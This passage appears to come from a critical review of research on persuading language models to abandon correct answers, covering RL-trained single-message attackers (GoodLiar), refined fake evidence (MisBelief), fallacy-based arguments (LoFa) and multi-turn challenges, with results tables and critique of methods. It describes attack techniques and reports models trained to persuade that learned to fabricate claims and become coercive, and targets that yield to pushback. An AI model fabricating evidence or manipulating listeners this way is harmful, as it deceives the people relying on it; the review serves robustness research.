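
Preference training of this kind uses a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the attacker keeps writing new messages and receives a reward for each one. Training then makes the kinds of message that earned high rewards more likely. The reward can be based only on whether the target model gave the false answer. Kim and Cho's 2025 system, GoodLiar, used reinforcement learning to write single lies about logical axioms.

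The largest effect reported for a single message comes from the August 2026 paper *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. According to its abstract, reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate against the model it was training on from about 24% to over 93%. The trained attacker also succeeded 83% of the time against Qwen-14B, 79% against Llama-3.1-8B and 25% against GPT-4o-mini.

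The rise of about 70 points is far more than Ju and colleagues obtained from preference training, though the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. A model that resists an untrained attacker three times out of four may still give in almost every time to one trained against it, so low success rates with ready-made messages are poor evidence that a model is robust.

Such an attacker may learn to lie more. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied two small Qwen3 models rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. On a test set named after London's Old Bailey court, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also became more coercive, and they invented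 more claims in two settings they had not trained on, a house viewing and a discussion of nutrition.

These games suggest why training on outcomes alone would help someone arguing for a false answer, although they don't test single messages against facts the listener already knows. There is no good evidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so an attacker who is allowed to invent evidence will be more persuasive by doing so.

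### Improving the evidence before sending it

An attacker can also improve a message without any training by having other models criticise and rewrite it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Facade of Truth* to build a test called MisBelief. They had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on reliable news articles, at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims openly contradict the facts, medium ones mix true context with invented details, and hard ones stay close to the article but distort its conclusion.

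GPT-4.1 then produced evidence for each claim by playing three roles. A planner wrote a first draft, a reviewer looked for conflicts with widely known facts, and a refiner rewrote the draft to remove those conflicts. The review and rewrite could repeat several times. The target model received only the claim and the finished evidence, in a single prompt, and rated the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

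The table gives the average ratings for easy and hard claims, first without evidence and then with evidence after three rounds of refinement.

| Model | Easy, claim alone | Easy, with evidence | Hard, claim alone | Hard, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.19 | 2.86 | 1.94 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.42 | 3.13 | 2.39 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-turbo | 1.28 | 3.00 | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.67 | 3.18 | 2.56 | 3.85 |
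| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 3.69 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.19 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 3.39 |

The effect of false evidence depended heavily on how it was made. For hard claims, evidence from an earlier method lowered GPT-5's average rating from 1.94 to 1.72. Evidence from one round of the new method raised it to 3.57, and two more rounds added only 0.34. Someone who tested GPT-5 with only the earlier evidence would have concluded that false evidence doesn't work on it.

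These ratings don't measure the share of correct answers that the models gave up. A model may have no memory of the news story behind a claim, and the reviewer's job was to remove anything that conflicted with common knowledge, so the method avoids contradicting what the target model knows. Wan and colleagues' human experts also found 89.5% of the evidence credible, so a model that rates a subtly distorted claim highly may be making a mistake that an informed person would make too.

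The easy claims are a closer test of whether a model can be moved off a fact it knows, because Wan and colleagues designed them so that a model could reject them from memory. On these claims, refined evidence raised GPT-5's average belief score from 1.19 to 2.86, just below the middle of the scale, which means it moved on average from confident disbelief to uncertainty. The paper's headline figure, a 93.0% average rise in belief scores, doesn't show whether a model ended up believing the claims. On a scale that starts at 1, GPT-5's shift to uncertainty is a 140% rise.

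Wan and colleagues tested a defence in which a second model assessed the apparent purpose of the evidence and generated a warning for the target model before it gave its rating. This consistently reduced the shift. Assessing purpose suits the problem because checking individual facts is unlikely to catch evidence from which another model has already removed the obvious errors.

### Do stronger models resist?

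The trained attacker's success rates suggest that its skill carries over well to other small open models but badly to GPT-4o-mini, where success fell to 25%. Training's contribution to that 25% depends on how often an untrained attacker would have succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. Training increased the rate fivefold if the untrained rate was 5%, but added almost nothing if it was 24%, the untrained attacker's rate against the training target. GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's cheaper model in 2024, so its result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

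A low transfer rate also doesn't show that a model would withstand an attacker trained against it directly, because the transferred attacker's messages were fitted to another model's weaknesses. Against its own training target, the same attacker's success rate started at about 24%, close to its final rate on GPT-4o-mini.

Ju and colleagues' results are consistent with the transfer figures. GPT-4o gave the false answer less often than any of the three small models under every strategy in the table. Its rate was 30% under fluency and between 7% and 23% under the other strategies, such as scarcity and repetition. This is probably partly because a larger model will have learned more of the obscure facts in CounterFact.

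LoFa, short for "logical fallacy", controls for knowledge better. Shen, Yuan and colleagues built it from the Farm questions in *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) to test how well models resist bad reasoning. One model generated fake scientific-sounding facts for each false answer, and ten writers turned these and some true facts into arguments, each using a different fallacy. The fallacies include circular reasoning, hasty generalisation, personal attacks and straw men (distorted versions of an opponent's view). Another model checked that each argument contained the intended fallacy.

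LoFa tests persuasion over several messages. As in Farm, the model first sees a bare assertion of the false answer, then up to three arguments of the same type in one conversation, and switching to "don't know" counts as resistance. Unlike Farm, LoFa drops questions on which the bare assertion succeeds, so its results cover only the answers that each model held more firmly.

The table shows the share of these remaining answers that had become wrong after three arguments, averaged over the four question sets. The averages are recalculated from the results for each set because some of the averages printed in the paper don't match those results.

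| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 74% | 41% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30% | 80% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 23% | 71% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34% | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 13% | 20% | 7% |

Larger Llama models resisted better overall, but size hardly helped against equivocation, which uses a word in two senses. An attacker might argue that Australia's "capital" is really the city where its money is, so the answer must be Sydney. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-70B at first insists that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup. The attacker keeps stretching the meaning of "host" until the model agrees that Brazil was a host "in a sense", and the model then picks Brazil when the tester asks again. Its mistake was to accept a different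 meaning of the question, and it may still have been able to say where the matches took place.

The OpenAI models were most vulnerable to appeals to authority. Shen and colleagues report that GPT-4 kept only 39.2% of its answers against these appeals on one question set, but it kept about 67% across all four sets. On that one set, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority. Reasoning may not help much against an invented expert because the argument follows well enough if the expert exists.

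The paper also concludes, too broadly, that models are more vulnerable to fallacies of distraction and distortion than to flawed reasoning. Red herrings, which change the subject, belong to the first group, but they were the least effective of the ten fallacies against GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

MisBelief is the one test here that doesn't fit the pattern of stronger models resisting better. GPT-5's rating of hard claims rose by almost two points, more than the much weaker Llama3-8B's did. A likely explanation is that a capable model has an advantage when it knows the fact and can check the message against it. When it doesn't know the fact, its skill at following an argument may not protect it. If so, a strong model should resist false claims about Australia's capital far better than false claims about a detail from last week's news, and a benchmark that mixes the two will be misleading about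 both.

### Trained messages and untrained conversations

Suppose a trained attacker gets a model to answer Sydney with one message in 90% of cases, while an untrained attacker manages 50% in a four-turn conversation. The attackers differ in training as well as in the number of turns, so we can't tell from this result whether a single message is the stronger form of attack. For the same reason, if a trained attacker's conversation beat a ready-made message, that would not show that conversations are better.

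Researchers can also train attackers for conversations, but this is harder than training them to write a single message. The outcome is known only at the end of the conversation, so it isn't clear which message deserves the credit. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) addresses this with a simulated listener whose belief can be read directly after every turn. The attacker's reward for a turn is the change in that belief, combined with a reward for the final outcome. Attackers trained this way did better than those trained on the outcome alone. The paper studies persuasion in general rather than factual questions with known answers, but it shows that multi-turn attackers can do better with training than without it.

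An attacker that learns by trial and error also sends its target model a great many messages before the final test, and it learns something from each about what works. Its one message in the test counts as a single try, but it has had far more practice than an attacker that is new to the model. The transfer results avoid part of this problem because the attacker did not practise on those models, and these results are also lower.

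A more basic reason to doubt that a single message could be inherently stronger is that an attacker with four turns can send the best single message first and stop if it works. If success at any turn counts, the best possible four-turn attack therefore can't do worse than the best possible single message. It could do worse only under other rules, for example if all four turns had to take place and only the last answer counted, or if the four messages combined could be no longer than the single one.

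Nobody has the best possible attack of either kind, and a single message may still be the better choice for an attacker with limited resources. Each attempt is short and produces an immediate result, so the attacker can train on more attempts with the same resources. This advantage comes from more efficient training, so it would shrink as methods for training multi-turn attacks improve.

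## Does one learned lie beat a multi-turn debate about logical axioms?

Kim and Cho (2025), in *GOODLIAR*, report that it does. They trained a small model to write a single deceptive passage against a basic principle of logic or mathematics. In 13 of 15 comparisons, its passages damaged the target model's answers more than texts from LLMaze did. LLMaze is their own method, in which a model debates the principle over several turns. This is the most direct comparison on questions of logic, but it doesn't establish that one message works better than a conversation. Kim and Cho chose the passages from 1,000 candidates using the same questions they then used to score them, and the target models probably never took part in a debate.

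### Five axioms and an entry test

An axiom is a statement that a system of reasoning takes as given. Kim and Cho chose four from mathematics and one from philosophy:

- Equality: if A = B and B = C, then A = C.
- Pairing: given two sets, A and B, some further set C has both of them in it.
- Order: if A < B and B < C, then A < C.
- Commutativity: A + B = B + A and A × B = B × A.
- Self-identity: everything is identical to itself.

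Their paper prints the first half of the commutativity axiom as "A+B = A+B", evidently by mistake, since the lies they trained against it are about whether order matters. The axiom also has real exceptions. Multiplication is commutative for ordinary numbers but not for matrices (grids of numbers with their own multiplication rule), and one of the GoodLiar passages includes this fact. That passage therefore contains at least one good reason for a model to withdraw its "yes".

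Before the attack, a model must pass a two-part test. The tester first asks it 1,000 times whether the axiom is true, and keeps the axiom only if the model answers "yes" every time. The model must then answer multiple-choice questions about the axiom with 100% accuracy, again over many trials. In one sample question, the model must work out what follows if city X shares a time zone with city Y, and Y with city Z.

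Kim and Cho ran all their experiments at a temperature of 0.001. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at this setting a model gives almost the same reply each time. Repeating the same question in 1,000 trials therefore reveals little more than asking it once. Rewording the question would have been a harder test.

### How the attacker learns

The attacker is Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The practice target is a second copy of the same model, which training does not change. The attacker writes one paragraph against the axiom, and the practice target reads it and states whether it still believes the axiom. The attacker gets a reward of 1 if the answer is "no" and 0 if it is "yes". Kim and Cho add a reward of 0.5 for "unsure" when they describe their experiments.

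Training tries to maximise the average reward:

J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ], with a drawn from π_θ(a | s).

Here, s is the instruction that names the axiom, a is the lie, R is the reward and π_θ is the attacker with parameters θ. Each round consists of one lie and one reward. The attacker never has to answer a reply, so it can't learn to follow up on a concession or rebut an objection.

The training method is called data-aggregated implicit language Q-learning. It starts with recorded lies and their rewards. From these, the attacker learns to estimate the likely reward of each possible continuation of a text and to prefer continuations with high estimates. A lucky success can make an estimate too high, so the method includes corrections that keep estimates down.

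After ten passes through the recorded lies, the attacker also writes 1,000 new ones per pass. The practice target grades them, and they are added to the recorded lies. A fifth of the time, the attacker is given ten earlier lies that worked and has to write something different, which keeps it from settling on one argument too early. Kim and Cho found that the new lies and the forced variety both raised the average reward.

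The most successful lies are weak arguments. One passage against the equality axiom gives an example in which B is 2 and C is 3, then states that B equals C. Another, against commutativity, shows that 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 both equal 6 but calls the match a coincidence. Training produced text that works on Phi-3, but much of it would not persuade a person who checked the arithmetic.

### The debate

LLMaze involves no training. It has four steps:

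1. Ask a model whether it believes the axiom.
2. Have it write a persuasive argument that the axiom is false.
3. Ask again, and if the model still believes the axiom, ask why.
4. Challenge its reasons with a deceptive counterargument, and continue in this way.

Unlike GoodLiar, this procedure can respond to the reasons a model gives. Kim and Cho don't state how many turns a debate lasted or which part of it they kept as the finished lie.

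### What the scores measure

The self-contradiction rate is the share of trials in which the target model stops affirming the axiom when given the lie. The second measure is how much the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions falls when it is given the lie. It is meant to show whether the lie also causes errors in conclusions that depend on the axiom.

The questions come under four headings that Kim and Cho took from the criteria for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

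| Dimension | What the questions check in GoodLiar | Themes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the belief survives scrutiny | Trust in logic, challenging scenarios |
| Coherence | Whether it stays consistent across lines of reasoning | Counterexamples, logical chains, higher-order thinking |
| Uniformity | Whether it holds in different contexts | Abstract reasoning, universality |
| Use | Whether the model can apply it in practice | Everyday examples, applied reasoning, critical thinking |

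The words mean something different in that essay, where they describe a representation inside the model. "Use" there means that the model draws on its internal marking of a sentence as true or false when it generates text. A "use" question in GoodLiar is about staff discounts or train departures. The approach in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) is closer to the essay's. Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity, and found that pushing this activity along the directions the probes identified reliably changed the model's behavior. Multiple-choice answers can't show whether a lie has changed a representation of this kind.

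Some of the sample questions also have doubtful answer keys. In one, word A is a synonym of B and B is a synonym of C, and the keyed answer is that A must be a synonym of C. But "difficult" is a synonym of "hard", and "hard" of "firm", while "difficult" doesn't mean "firm". Another question requires a conclusion about cities A and C but gives only a link between B and C, with no information on how A is related to B. A passage urging the model to consider context could move it to a better answer on such questions, and this would be scored as damage.

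### The results by axiom and model

The table shows the percentage fall in multiple-choice accuracy. "Three lies" means the three most effective GoodLiar passages joined into one message. The LLMaze columns name the model that wrote the text, and the second column names the model that read it.

| Axiom | Target model | GoodLiar, best lie | GoodLiar, three lies | LLMaze, by GPT-4o | LLMaze, by GPT-4o-mini | LLMaze, by GPT-3.5 |
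|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Phi-3 | 48.5 | 23.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 48.1 | 65.4 | 36.5 | 4.8 | 30.8 |
| Pairing | Phi-3 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 31.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 15.4 | 23.1 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Order | Phi-3 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 28.7 | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 20.7 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
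| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.6 | 7.7 | 38.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Commutativity | Phi-3 | 37.5 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 35.2 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Self-identity | Phi-3 | 71.3 | 60.0 | 40.7 | 20.0 | 9.5 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 26.2 | 42.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 27.4 |
| Average | Phi-3 | 55.3 | 42.8 | 27.8 | 16.2 | 10.9 |
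| | GPT-3.5 | 23.3 | 19.3 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 23.2 | 34.0 | 21.7 | 10.6 | 21.8 |

GoodLiar's 13 wins were counted by comparing its best version with the best of the three LLMaze texts in each row. Its versions include a summary of the three lies, which was weaker on average than the best lie on every model. One of the wins was by 35.2 to 35.0.

The best single lie, the attack the paper studies, beat all three LLMaze texts in 10 of the 15 rows. These were all five rows for Phi-3, the model GoodLiar was trained against, and five of the ten rows for other models. This comparison puts GoodLiar at a disadvantage because it sets one text against three. Against GPT-4o's texts alone, the best lie won 12 rows, lost two and tied one.

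The size of the advantage also depends on the target model. On Phi-3, the best lie lowered accuracy by 55.3% on average, compared with 27.8% for GPT-4o's text. On GPT-4o-mini, the advantage almost disappeared, with drops of 23.2% and 21.7%. Kim and Cho also list GPT-4o as a target, but they give no scores for it, only charts of the kinds of question it got wrong.

For every axiom, joining three lies in one message did more damage than the best lie alone on GPT-4o-mini, but less on Phi-3. A plausible reason is that the best lie fitted Phi-3 so well that adding the other two only weakened its effect. On a model with different weaknesses, three arguments give a better chance that one of them works. An attacker can therefore gain from using several arguments even in a single turn.

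Some of these percentages represent very few questions. GPT-3.5's drops of 5.26% and 10.53% on the equality axiom equal 1/19 and 2/19, so they probably reflect one and two questions out of 19 that it had first answered correctly.

Kim and Cho report an average self-contradiction rate of 84.44% for GoodLiar and 67.11% for LLMaze. The table shows the rates for each target model, averaged over the five axioms.

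| Target model | GoodLiar, best lie | GoodLiar, three lies | LLMaze, by GPT-4o | LLMaze, by GPT-4o-mini | LLMaze, by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The three joined lies account for much of the gap. The best lie alone averages 80.0% over the three targets, and the LLMaze texts by GPT-4o-mini average 76.7%. Each average covers 15 axiom-target pairs, and at near-zero temperature almost every pair scores 0% or 100%. Switching one pair from 0% to 100% raises the average by 6.7 points, about twice the difference between 76.7% and 80.0%.

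The two measures often disagree. After reading the best lie, GPT-4o-mini still affirmed the equality axiom in every trial, yet its accuracy on the questions fell by 48.1%. GPT-3.5 rejected the axiom every time, but its accuracy fell by only 5.3%. If GPT-3.5 had really given up the principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, it should have made many more mistakes. This result fits poorly with Kim and Cho's description of their lies as overriding deeply held beliefs and causing errors to cascade.

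### Picking the winner on the exam questions

Kim and Cho had the trained attacker write 1,000 lies, and Phi-3 answered the multiple-choice questions after reading each one. They kept the lies that misled Phi-3 on the most questions and then scored them on those same questions. This is a form of best-of-k with k = 1,000.

Suppose all the lies are equally good, and each has a 10% chance of misleading Phi-3 on each of 20 questions. A lie would then mislead the model on two questions on average, but the best of 1,000 lies would have a 91% chance of misleading it on seven or more, a fall in accuracy of at least 35%. On 20 new questions, that same lie would be expected to mislead it on two. The real lies surely differ in quality, and training did improve their average score, so luck can't explain the whole result. But the published figures don't show how much of the result is luck, and measuring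 that would have required held-out questions.

This kind of selection should inflate the Phi-3 results most, because Phi-3 was used to make the selection and was also one of the models tested. The other models answered the same questions but were not used to make the selection. The results fit this pattern, although training against Phi-3 would also produce it.

It is unclear whether Kim and Cho also selected the LLMaze texts for effectiveness. In their general outline of both methods, they write that they sample 1,000 deceptive statements and keep the most effective. In their detailed account, they mention this step only for GoodLiar and describe the LLMaze texts simply as lies that the larger models generated. If the detailed account is complete, the table compares the best of 1,000 lies with an unselected debate text.

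The choice of questions also favours a large effect. Kim and Cho included only questions that Phi-3 answered correctly without a lie, so its accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Any distracting paragraph might have lowered it, and they report no test with an irrelevant passage of the same length. The GPT models may have started below 100%, and the figures give only their relative change.

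Kim and Cho explain GoodLiar's success by the range of its lies. On the self-identity axiom, Phi-3's wrong answers were spread more widely over the four dimensions after a GoodLiar passage than after an LLMaze one. But Kim and Cho chose the passages by how many questions each affected, and an attack that affects more questions will usually touch more dimensions. The wider spread may therefore be a result of the selection rather than a reason for the success.

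The comparison also sets a trained attacker against an untrained one. Kim and Cho designed both methods, and researchers have more reason to improve their main method than the baseline they compare it with. In their abstract, they claim only that GoodLiar outperforms "simple multi-turn prompting methods". This is narrower than a claim about conversations in general, but a single baseline of their own design is weak evidence even for the narrower claim.

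### Did the target models ever have the debate?

Kim and Cho define both measures by what happens after they supply the lie "as a prompt". They also had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 write the LLMaze texts and tested them on other models, including Phi-3. It seems, then, that a debate with one model produced a text and the target model read only that text, since Phi-3 can't have made concessions in a debate that GPT-4o had.

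On that reading, every figure in the tables comes from a single-prompt attack. The tables compare two ways of writing one message, by training a small model or by putting a larger one through a debate. The results show that training can produce a more damaging message, at least for the model the attacker trained against, but they don't show what a live debate would have done.

In two rows per axiom, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini each read an LLMaze text that they had written themselves, so the target could have gone through the whole debate, but Kim and Cho don't say that it did. They list as a limitation that their training handles each lie separately and doesn't cover attacks that spread several connected claims across a long conversation.

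### A murder case

Kim and Cho also trained an attacker to argue for the defence in a criminal trial. They gave Phi-3 a summary of the case of Pamela Smart, whom an American court convicted of conspiring to murder her husband, and then an argument for her innocence. Phi-3 had to choose between guilty, not guilty and unsure. The trained attacker wrote 20 arguments, and Phi-3 never chose guilty after any of them.

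This shows that the training method can work outside mathematics, at least against the model the attacker had practised on. Kim and Cho tested no second model and no LLMaze debate in this case, and they don't report what Phi-3 answered without a defence argument. A verdict also isn't a logical truth, and an argument that questions the main witnesses' reliability needn't be deceptive, since according to the summary they testified in exchange for plea deals.

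### A student project with several turns

In 2026, three students in a Stanford reinforcement learning course built a multi-turn version of GoodLiar. Their report, in Stanford's *CS224R Final Projects*, has the limits of coursework, including little computing power and a single training run for each setting. It is still useful here because the students also tried to reproduce the single-turn result.

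The researchers kept Phi-3 as both attacker and target and let the attacker send further messages when the first one failed. They trained the attacker in four ways, two using GoodLiar's own method and two using proximal policy optimisation, a standard technique that let them update the attacker after every turn. Some rewards measured small shifts in the target's answer probabilities, so the attacker could learn from a message that weakened the target's "yes" without overturning it.

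The students found only 20 public sample questions from the original study, all on the equality axiom. They wrote 80 more for a total of 100, with 20 for each axiom under the same four headings. They kept questions that Phi-3 got wrong at the start, so its score could rise as well as fall. They also tested one lie per axiom instead of the best of 1,000. The table compares their results with the original ones for Phi-3. The original figures are percentage changes from a perfect score, so they are comparable with changes in points.

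| Axiom | GoodLiar, best of 1,000 lies | Students, single-turn version | Students, multi-turn version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | −48.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Pairing | −61.2 | 0 | −5 |
| Order | −58.0 | +5 | 0 |
| Commutativity | −37.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Self-identity | −71.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −55.3 | 0 | −3 |

Each axiom has 20 questions, so one question is worth five percentage points. Phi-3 lost one correct answer and gained another in the single-turn version, and lost three out of 100 in the multi-turn version in the setting shown here. The score for self-identity, which fell the most in the original study, didn't change under any of the four training methods.

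The effect almost disappeared, which is a reason to suspect that choosing lies and filtering questions produced much of it in the original. But the students also trained for less time and used mostly new questions, and any of these changes could have weakened the attack.

The students suggest that models may resist better over several turns than the original single-turn results imply. Their own figures don't support this, since their single-turn version had no average effect either. The figures also don't show that several turns work better than one, because three questions are too few and the two versions differ in training method and training length as well as number of turns.

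The students also conclude that a lie tends to shift some aspects of a belief and leave others intact. For example, under all four methods, accuracy on the equality axiom fell for the uniformity questions and rose for the use questions. But each axiom has only four uniformity questions and six use questions. When a lie changes only one or two of 20 answers, it can affect only some categories, regardless of how the belief changed.

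They tried five further statements that extend or combine the axioms, such as "if A < B, then A + C < C + B". Accuracy on two of these fell under all four methods, which could mean that errors about an axiom spread to statements that depend on it. But each statement was tested with five questions, so one changed answer changes accuracy by 20 points.

The project has a more basic problem as a test of conversation. Most of the successful training runs succeeded with one message, and the students usually ended an exchange once the target gave in, so the attacker had little chance to learn what to do in a second or third turn. For the final scores, the students placed one generated lie before each question. Phi-3 therefore read a single message before answering, as in the original study, even when the attacker had trained for several turns.

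## What does the conversation itself add?

A longer conversation gives an attacker room for more argument, more chances to succeed, and a history that is part of the input for each of the target model's replies. Only the history requires a conversation, since a longer message can hold more argument and fresh attempts give more chances. Few experiments isolate the effect of this history. In the one that comes closest, seven of eight models abandoned more correct answers when a counterargument came as the user's reply than when they compared it with their own answer side by side. The gap was large for only three models, all from Meta's Llama family.

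A model's earlier concessions can help the attacker, while its earlier defences of the right answer can make it harder to persuade. Cai calls the second effect "refusal inertia" and argues that it makes models look more robust than they are. Both effects can occur in the same conversation, and a flip rate measures only their combined result.

### Most of the change comes early

Tan and colleagues repeated the question after each of their three persuasive messages, so they could see when the answers changed. The first message had the largest effect on accuracy and confidence. Later messages had less effect, although weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B remained easier to persuade. The paper plots the accuracy after the first and second messages but doesn't give the exact values.

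In one sample conversation that shows the pattern, Llama-3.1-8B answers a safety question correctly, and the attacker then cites a different official body in each of three messages. The table gives the probability the model assigned to each option.

| Point in the conversation | Correct option | Attacker's option |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% |
| After the first message | 18% | 81% |
| After the second | 7% | 91% |
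| After the third | 1% | 98% |

The model changed its answer after the first message, and the other two messages only made it more confident in the new answer. In another sample, the user argued for the right answer to a history question that the same model had got wrong. After the first message, the model agreed with the user in its reply but picked a third option, also wrong, when the tester asked again. It chose the right answer only after the second message, with 97% probability. So later messages can change the answer, though two examples don't show how often they do.

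The shrinking effect of later turns has at least three possible explanations. First, fewer correct answers remain to be changed. GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its correct answers over three turns. If each message had changed 21% of the answers that were still correct, the losses would have been 21%, 17% and 13% of the original total, so the first turn would have looked strongest even though all three were equally effective. Second, the later messages contain little new material, since all three assert the same answer and make the same type of appeal. Third, rejecting the first message may make a model more likely to reject the second.

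To help tell these apart, researchers could take the questions on which the first message failed and send the second message in a new conversation. If it worked better there than as a second turn, the conversation history had made the model more resistant. Tan and colleagues didn't run this test.

### The same argument as a reply and as an option

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave models the same argument in two settings. They took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and had models reason before answering. For each of eight target models, they selected questions that another model had answered differently, and used that other model's reasoning as the challenge. No model had been told to deceive, so the challenges were honest mistakes or corrections. The target model's first answer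 was right in about half the cases, and whenever it was wrong, the challenger's answer was right.

In the first setting, the target model's answer appeared in the transcript as its own earlier turn, followed by the other model's full reasoning as a user message. In the second, a single prompt presented the question and both answers and asked the model to choose the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model switched from an initially correct answer to the challenger's wrong one.

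| Model | User's reply | Side by side | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | +5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | +10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | +4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | +10.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | +36.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | +23.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | +31.2 |
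| Average | 45.2% | 31.0% | +14.2 |

The difference varies by model family, averaging about 31 points for the three Llama models and about 4 points for the other five. The differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini could easily be due to chance, since they are based on roughly 190 and 240 questions, although the paper marks the one for GPT-4.1-mini as statistically significant.

This result counts against refusal inertia as a general rule. If models tended to stick to what they had already written, they should have kept more correct answers in the conversation, where the right answer was their own, but only GPT-4o-mini did. Kim and Khashabi observed that when models gave way, they seldom apologised and instead bent or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. Longer attacks may differ, because a model that has rejected the same claim three times may be harder to persuade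 than one that has answered once.

The models also corrected more of their mistakes when the challenge came as a reply, 66.4% on average compared with 55.6% when the answers were presented side by side. The conversation therefore made them more willing to adopt the other answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and Khashabi report a "net gain in accuracy" of 21.1 points for the reply and 24.6 for the side-by-side prompt, which they calculate by subtracting the share of right answers lost from the share of wrong answers corrected. With half the first answers right, the actual gains are about half as large. The gain is still slightly larger for the side-by-side prompt, which supports the paper's advice that users who want to correct a model should put both answers to it in a new session.

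However, a side-by-side prompt is quite different from a single-prompt attack because it shows the target model a full argument for the right answer, which an attacker would leave out. Sending only the question and the false argument in a new conversation might mislead the model more often than either setting did here. Kim and Khashabi didn't test that, so their experiment shows that the framing of a disagreement matters, but not that a conversation is more effective than a single message.

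### How much argument, and in what tone

Kim and Khashabi also varied the user's reply. The formal versions asked the model to assess the challenger's full reasoning, half of it, or only the final answer. In the casual versions, the reply imitated an ordinary user who expressed doubt and suggested another answer, pointed out one disagreement, or flatly stated what the answer should be. The table gives averages over the eight models.

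| Form of the challenge | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31.0% | 55.6% |
| Formal reply, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal reply, half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal reply, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Casual reply, doubt and another answer | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual reply, one point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% |
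| Casual reply, flat statement | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Adding the full reasoning to a formal reply raised the share of right answers lost from 16.4% to 45.2%. All these replies came at the same point in the conversation, so an attacker can gain a lot by adding argument without adding turns. Kim and Khashabi write that more reasoning raised every rate for every model, but GPT-4.1 lost slightly fewer of its right answers when it was shown half the reasoning (9.6%) than when it was shown only the answer (10.1%).

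The quality of the reasoning mattered as well as the amount. In a sample of 319 full-reasoning cases, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the challenger's and the target model's arguments on a 25-point scale. The challenger's argument averaged 0.89 points higher when the target changed its answer, and the target's averaged 2.58 points higher when it kept its answer. Many of these challenges were correct, though, so part of the effect may be that right answers tend to come with better reasoning.

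Wording had a larger effect than reasoning. The flat statement and the formal answer-only reply both name an answer without arguing for it, yet models abandoned 75.7% of their right answers after the first and 16.4% after the second. Tone may not fully explain the difference, since the formal reply explicitly asks the model to take its earlier analysis into account, while the model could treat the flat statement as a correction or an instruction.

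The casual replies also fit the suggestion that repetition had less effect in the Farm test than in Tan and colleagues' test because the Farm attacker stated the claim only as a belief. Here, the models abandoned 42.5% of their right answers when the user gave a tentative opinion, compared with 75.7% when the user stated the claim flatly. Unless both attacks state the claim the same way, a few words could therefore determine whether a conversation or a single message appears more effective.

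### Longer exchanges on questions without a known answer

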